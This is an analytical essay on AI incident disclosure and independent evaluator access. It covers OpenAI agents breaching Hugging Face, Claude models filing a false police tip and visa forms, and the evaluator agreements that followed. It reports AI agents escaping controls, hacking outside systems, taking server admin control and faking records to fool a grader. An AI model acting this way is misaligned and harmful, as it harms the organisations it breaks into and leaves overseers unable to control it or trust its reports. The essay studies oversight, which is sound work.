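Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to examine its agents, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence. The agents' files contained some credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

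OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond, and no outsider was in a position to see the warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

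### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. The two nonprofits reached an agreement with the company on 29 July, and three investigators worked at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes their terms.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six in total, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, picked by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find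 the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity, a conclusion they could not have reached after two days.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

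OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards agents had used in training since May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how much damage the intruders did, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned repairs. Three people could hardly have covered all this in six days, and METR knows most about the behaviour of AI agents. But Hugging Face would presumably have cared most about the damage and the repairs. Reading the report as a verdict on OpenAI's handling of the incident would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

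The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state at the top of the report that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommended this kind of statement. Readers can hold METR to it, although they cannot check it.

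METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because people could not have read the transcripts in the time available. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was 5 million, one pass through 1,300 transcripts would have taken nearly three hours at the speed OpenAI first allowed and about 16 minutes at the speed it allowed on the last visit. OpenAI therefore controlled how thoroughly the investigators could search as well as what they could see. They did much of the work with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, and they warn that the AI agents doing the analysis were often unreliable. Another developer's model would have avoided relying on a model involved in the breach, but using one would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a rival.

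In a footnote that bears on their independence, the investigators say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which gives readers some evidence that the investigators were candid. About 1,200 agents used the forbidden message board, some 700 joined the attack, and about 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked. Fear of losing access did not keep these findings out, but it may have softened the tone, which matters to readers who skim. Only OpenAI and the investigators know what changed. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence,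 told Reuters in a story carried by The Indian Express that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Gujarat experiment removed factories' power over the selection and fees of their auditors. METR's policy deals with fees, but METR still needs developers to invite it back.

### What Hugging Face, regulators and the public learned

Hugging Face discovered the breach itself but needed OpenAI to confirm the cause. The confirmation was useful because OpenAI's records showed where the agents had put what they took. Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it more technical than OpenAI's report, published four weeks later, which contained no code and left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

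By the end of August the public could compare accounts from the victim, the company responsible and the invited investigators. This was an unusually good level of disclosure, and it depended on the victim being a technology company that could analyse an attack. A hospital probably could not have written such an account. The agents also used a customer's account at another service to store material. OpenAI's report calls that service "Organization 1", and the public still does not know its name.

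It is less clear what regulators learned. OpenAI's account of its initial response covers its dealings with Hugging Face, the maker of the compromised server software, its lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, but mentions no report to a regulator. Officials may have been told privately, but if not, they learned of the incident when the public did.

California's mandatory reporting probably did not apply to this breach. Nobody has reported that it caused a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so only the law's provision on models that deceive their developers could have covered it. OpenAI's agents did escape its controls, some faked records, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than provoke deception. But METR found only small-scale faking, and the agents were trying to fool an automatic marker that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. OpenAI could argue that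 this did not show the materially increased risk of catastrophe that the law requires.

The developer makes that judgement first and has 15 days from discovery to report. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August. The investigators did not have the fuller set of transcripts by then, and published their evidence about concealment three weeks later. If OpenAI did file a report, the public could not get it through a records request.

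Lawsuits may reveal more about the breach. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the breach. A small nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued in September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that its founder, Tyler Whitmer, took action after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and agreed to be bought by the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit".

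The nonprofit says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without authorisation, and claims the right to sue under the state's unfair competition law. That law normally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, although in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association count staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss. The nonprofit's right to sue may therefore be contested before the court looks at any of OpenAI's records. The Attorney General, who sues on the public's behalf, does not have to show a loss.

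### The false tip and other unintended actions

The false tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as if it had information about a case. The site marked the message as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

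*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes similar cases in which Claude submitted forms it should not have, exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal. It said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

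Some names became public anyway. According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a model submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported them on 8 October.

Withholding a university's name while it repairs a server seems reasonable, and the public loses little. The university itself needs the technical details. The police also needed to know, even though the tip did no harm, because only they could check their records and confirm that nobody had acted on it. If an investigator had followed up the tip, the victim's family and anyone who came under suspicion would also have had a claim to be told, most sensibly by the police.

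The table compares how long the developers took to find these incidents with how long they then took to tell those affected. It includes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's July account describes three of them, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes the other.

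| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | April at the earliest | Late July | By the end of July, except for one organisation |
| Another intrusion by a Claude model | January | August | By 9 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
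| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Most of the delay came before the developer knew of the incident. For the police tip, 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic discovered it. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, but none of the organisations affected by the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July had noticed them until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026).

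### Data-breach laws and the White House's demand

Data breach laws are the obvious model for a duty to notify. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware that personal data has leaked, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. California gives companies 30 days from discovering a breach to notify residents whose data an intruder has taken, and prescribes headings for the letter, such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do".

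Anthropic's notice after nine days would have missed the GDPR's deadline for telling the regulator but easily met California's deadline for telling residents. Neither deadline would have started to run during the 72 days when Anthropic didn't know about the incident. The GDPR partly makes up for this by requiring appropriate security measures, including ones that let an organisation find out promptly whether a breach has occurred. Without a comparable duty to look for incidents, a notice deadline would do little for the Philadelphia police and might reward a company for not searching its logs.

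These laws also put the duty to notify on whoever held the data. That makes sense if the intruder is a criminal, who won't notify the victims. OpenAI had records of most of what its agents did, yet under breach law Hugging Face would have had to notify anyone whose personal data the agents took. Breach law would not have covered the false tip, because no data leaked.

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called the process "not optional" and said it expected Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public. This goes further than California's law, which does not require anyone to tell the victims. But as Curi and colleagues point out, the unit did not say what would happen to a company that did not comply. It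 also did not define an incident or set a deadline in days. It told Anthropic to help "any harmed Americans", which would leave out the patient in Ghana.

### How an air-accident inquiry differs

Plane crash investigations begin without an invitation from the airline. The table compares the rules of Annex 13 with what happened in the two cases.

| | Air-accident inquiry | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's website incidents |
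|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The state where the accident happened | OpenAI, for its own inquiry and METR's; Hugging Face, for its own | Anthropic |
| Who sets the questions | The investigating authority | OpenAI and METR, for METR's inquiry | Anthropic |
| Who may take part | States connected to the aircraft; with fewer rights, states whose citizens died or were seriously injured | OpenAI's staff and the investigators it invited | Anthropic's staff; affected agencies received notice |
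| Who publishes | The investigating state | Each inquiry separately, METR's after OpenAI's redactions | Anthropic, with separate statements from the police and a State Department official |

Aviation investigators also show drafts to interested parties. The participating states have 60 days to comment, and the investigating state must then either amend the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comments to it. Readers can therefore see objections that the investigators rejected. The final METR report does not show OpenAI's comments on tone and emphasis.

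An independent investigation can still include the manufacturer's engineers. The US National Transportation Safety Board brings in staff from the airline and the manufacturer as formal participants because they understand the aircraft, but it keeps out their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. A similar inquiry into the Hugging Face breach could have brought together OpenAI's researchers, Hugging Face's engineers and METR's investigators. The investigators would not have needed an invitation, so they would have had no reason to worry about losing future ones. They could still have kept some material secret, as aviation investigators do with cockpit recordings.

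The comparison favors METR in some respects. METR published four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI, while Annex 13 aims for a final report within a year, by which time the AI models in question would probably be obsolete. If a breach affects servers in several countries, it may also be hard to say where it took place, and so which state should lead the investigation. People notice a plane crash, whereas an inquiry into the false tip could have started only after Anthropic found the tip.

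### Incidents that stay hidden

OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the breach, so a developer cannot plausibly claim that such access is impossible or takes months to arrange. The Philadelphia police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them, so nobody can assume that affected parties will notice an incident and ask about it.

The cases cannot show how often incidents happen or how often developers disclose them, because both developers had decided to publish. A company that found an incident and told nobody would not appear in the evidence. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert cited by Reuters suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents that they missed or kept quiet. The cases also cannot show whether a harsher report from METR would have discouraged developers from inviting it to investigate.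 Testing that would take many incidents, some with blunt investigators and some with tactful ones, and a way to count the invitations developers decided not to make.

Companies can miss incidents even when they are looking for them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three intrusions, but the search overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, whose investigation at Anthropic was to run for an initial eight weeks, according to SecurityWeek. The set included the January intrusion. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, though it had not yet discovered the false tip. The organisation that Claude had broken into in January got its notice at least partly because an outsider was about to read the records.

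## Cases of standing access for evaluators and governments

An investigation like METR's at OpenAI can begin only after an incident and at the company's invitation. An evaluator who already works inside the company can read its records before anyone has noticed a problem. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators of this kind as a first step towards slowing AI development. Sam Altman responded by pledging "employee-like access" for outsiders at OpenAI.

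When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let it use a "railfree" version of the model and read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) began its post with a note on independence, saying that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

### The dispute over editorial control

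Both companies promised more freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, according to the Reuters story in The Indian Express. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also set out four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles, which gave the company time to fix findings before publication. That delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, which wouldn't help an attacker.

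In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the evaluations should work, so each company could decide that for itself.

Evaluators tried to settle the terms of access first. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of minimum conditions, which also asks for broad access and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, published its own conditions on 30 September. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines the evaluator's job as verifying or falsifying specific safety claims the developer has made. Apollo warned that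 embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

In private, the companies asked for much more control than their public statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said that the Reuters report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it only redacted confidential information and did not seek approval over whole reports.

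The companies' main fear was that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. Both would probably reduce leaks, but staff are unlikely to speak freely to an evaluator while a colleague watches. An evaluator with only one developer to study would also depend on that developer for all its access. The Gujarat trial removed this kind of dependence by assigning auditors at random.

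### Anthropic's agreements

On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see the sensitive material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

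Anthropic's staff may talk to the six embedded METR employees much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Model architecture is the most important for safety of the few subjects that stay off limits, because a model's design can affect how easily anyone can monitor it. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic withholds architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share these details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

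METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and company practices without approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's wording on both points. Fixing the categories in advance is an improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI could redact any non-public information, because it prevents Anthropic from adding new grounds after reading an embarrassing draft.

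METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those on the lowest do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is on that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. Anthropic says that newer partners start with fewer rights while they show that they can keep secrets and do the work. That is a fair reason for a trial period, but the public needs to know which tier a report's evaluator is on. A favourable review from the lowest tier could mean that the evaluator found nothing wrong, or that Anthropic did not approve its criticisms.

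Accenture and its AI business Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, and test their alignment and safeguards. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of this work, according to Clubic, although Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially. It thinks that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

METR takes no fees, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt its independence from Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs can bias an evaluator, as money can. In May, however, METR judged that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR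 more access than any other evaluator. This is only one case, but it is some evidence against the worry that a developer will always drop an evaluator that criticises it.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the protocols on matters such as redaction, employee discussions and cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

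Apollo will test four claims over four months: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Six people working for four months amounts to roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three people who spent six days on the Hugging Face breach. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

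Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December assessing how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, is better described as a supplier to OpenAI than as an outside check. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work.

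The table covers the agreements whose main purpose is to assess the developer.

| Agreement | Who selects | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who can publish | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR takes no fee but uses models free | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | METR, after redactions in preset categories | METR can publicly dispute a redaction |
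| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic, in the first phase | Less than METR | Accenture, with rights more limited than METR's | Anthropic can comment on and approve new evaluators' reports |
| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI, which also decides which staff Apollo may interview | OpenAI supplies computing power | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and flagged behaviour | Apollo, after redactions; remarks by staff need attestation or independent proof | Apollo can explain how cuts and refusals limit its conclusions |
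| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR, after redactions of confidential information | METR can disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A few models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Transluce, except results on internal-only models | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

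Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This leaves a large gap, because outsiders have no other way of learning about these models and the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test. The complete report will go to OpenAI's board committee, which oversees the company from within, while outsiders will read an edited version.

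Apollo's agreement contains the most unusual rule, which bars Apollo from publishing anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher mentioned that a monitoring tool was off for a week during training and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs itself, and OpenAI decides which logs it sees. One defence of the rule is that employees can be mistaken, and a published report should not rest on an offhand remark. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused an attestation, but readers would learn only that something went unconfirmed.

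Apollo also has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

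Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. It objects that OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary pilots but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. By 4 December Apollo had also complained. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes its head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo could test its claim about training for only a fraction of the cases that matter, and a finding of no subversion would mean little.

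### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who are allowed to interview staff still need staff who are not afraid to answer. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Two of the three link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, but OpenAI denies the connection.

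Outsiders cannot settle whether the employees OpenAI dismissed had mishandled confidential information, because the evidence is in the company's personnel files and messages. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that, for now, developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as evidence against self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. That goes too far if OpenAI's account is true, since any company may dismiss people for mishandling confidential information. But the dismissals could have much the same effect on the remaining staff either way. An employee who is unsure what they may disclose will say less to an evaluator, especially if the evaluator must first report the conversation to the company.

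All three dismissed researchers later criticised the November terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, weeks after Altman had promised much more, and asking colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all. California's frontier law might not have protected an employee who took concerns to METR, because outside evaluators are not among the recipients it lists.

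### Government testers

Governments had standing access before the nonprofits did. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. The agreements were voluntary, and most government testing in the United States and Britain still is.

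A voluntary arrangement does not guarantee that the public will learn anything. The US government has shown its framework for reviewing frontier models only to the participating companies, and a coalition of outside groups has written asking for its release. CAISI has reportedly paused its public reports. Anthropic decided not to submit one of its models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot require developers to submit models.

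Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell how demanding a standard a model met when it "passed" review. Without CAISI's reports, they cannot distinguish a model that CAISI tested and found safe from one it never tested. Without a British test, the British government has no findings of its own and must rely on American ones or the company's, even though British hospitals are as exposed to a dangerous model as they were before Anthropic made its decision.

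Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, can demand documents, and usually keep their findings confidential. METR works at Anthropic's invitation and cannot order the company to do anything, but it can publish. The British institute has a public mandate, as bank examiners do, but lacks their powers, so a developer can decline to cooperate.

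### The case for secrecy and the case against

Giving evaluators access increases the risk of a leak. METR has posted a note on two security incidents it suffered in 2026. With six people inside Anthropic and an assessment under way at OpenAI, METR is an obvious target for anyone who wants either company's secrets. Clubic reports that, as one of Anthropic's safeguards, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

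Confidentiality can also make access possible. If every government test of an unfinished model led to a public report, some developers would presumably stop volunteering their models.

Bucknall and colleagues described an overlap between what a developer wants to hide and what an evaluator needs, and a person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that it leads to arguments and redactions. Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects a training method or hides a weak safeguard, and a company hiding a weak safeguard has an interest in saying that it is protecting a training method. Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses this by letting a reader of the full text comment on the redactions. OpenAI's agreements provide a weaker check because they allow redactions on broader grounds.

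Neither argument for secrecy fits the American review framework very well. A list of criteria is not an attack method or a trade secret. The government could reasonably worry that publishing the tests would help developers train their models to pass, but the participating developers are the only outsiders who have seen the framework. Secrecy keeps it from researchers, states and voters, who could criticise it, but not from the developers, who have the most reason to game it. The government should protect the test questions, but it could publish the standard that a model must meet.

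CAISI's pause is harder to assess because some of its findings might well be dangerous to publish. CAISI could still publish which models it had tested, when, and with what kind of access, since none of that would help an attacker.

### Who got access, and why

Leverage best predicts which outsiders got standing access. The companies had spent the summer explaining rogue agents and were preparing for stock market listings. In the same week as the November agreements, California sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents. A respected evaluator could give or withhold credibility that the companies could not give themselves. Under the salience model, this ability is a form of power, even though an evaluator that depends on invitations has little power of other kinds. Governments that could reward or punish a developer also got better access than those that could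 not.

Expertise was also necessary, but neither expertise nor leverage can explain the differences in access. METR sees nearly everything the risk teams see at Anthropic but only one training run at OpenAI, although its skills are the same at both companies and its leverage was presumably much the same. As long as access is voluntary, it depends a good deal on what each developer's managers are willing to give.

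Delegated authority was a poorer guide to who got access. Although the British institute answers to Parliament, it did not get the model, while METR, which answers to its own board, got a desk. Voters whose governments signed the accord or drew up the review framework got no published standard and no vote on one. Where public authority did lead to access, it was backed by some means of pressure. For example, California's Attorney General can obtain records in his lawsuit because a court will enforce his requests.

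Whether a group had been affected by AI predicted almost nothing about whether it got access. The closest exception is Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into and which is now in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. But Hugging Face also has technical skill, Nvidia owns it or soon will, and the developer it may evaluate is not the one that harmed it. No hospital group, users' association, trade union or affected community took part in any of these agreements. These are a few well-publicised cases from one autumn, and developers may have less public arrangements that would change this pattern.

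### The cryptography findings

Late in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages. Very few people can safely know the details, because any thief or spy who learned a working method for breaking a common form of encryption could use it. The case is similar to the earlier example of the hacking model, but it affects almost everyone who uses a computer or a bank, rather than just patients.

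American officials urged a faster switch to newer encryption but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from results Anthropic had just published, so it evidently knew something about them too. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

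In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, also wants careful disclosure. But in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

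Goldwasser and the companies agree that publishing an attack today would be reckless. They differ more over how much protection restriction gives. If other laboratories will soon find the same weaknesses, secrecy gives time for repairs and is worth keeping only while somebody is making them. Her argument also raises a problem for the companies' safeguards, because an independent cryptographer has to attack a system to check whether it is safe. A model that refuses to help with attacks could hold the cryptographer back while a hostile government uses a model of its own.

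Anthropic's published results show how outsiders can help when they have the details. On 30 November the company released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, one of which described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers soon judged that the attack did not break the American standards, warned that it would probably improve, and advised continuing the move to the newer systems. Nobody outside the small group of recipients can assess the unpublished findings in this way. The companies may be right that there is no immediate threat, but the public has to rely on the developers and on officials who have seen the evidence.

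The distribution fits a combination of leverage and delegation. The US government has legal authority over both companies and can put pressure on them, and its agencies have the expertise to understand the findings. Affectedness explains the general warning, which is probably all that most people could use. But the distribution leaves out a large middle group of banks, hospitals, software makers and foreign governments that have to replace the vulnerable systems and need to know which to replace first. A hospital in Ghana can read that it should switch sooner, but neither the companies nor the US government has any duty to answer if its managers ask whether that means the records server or the payment system.
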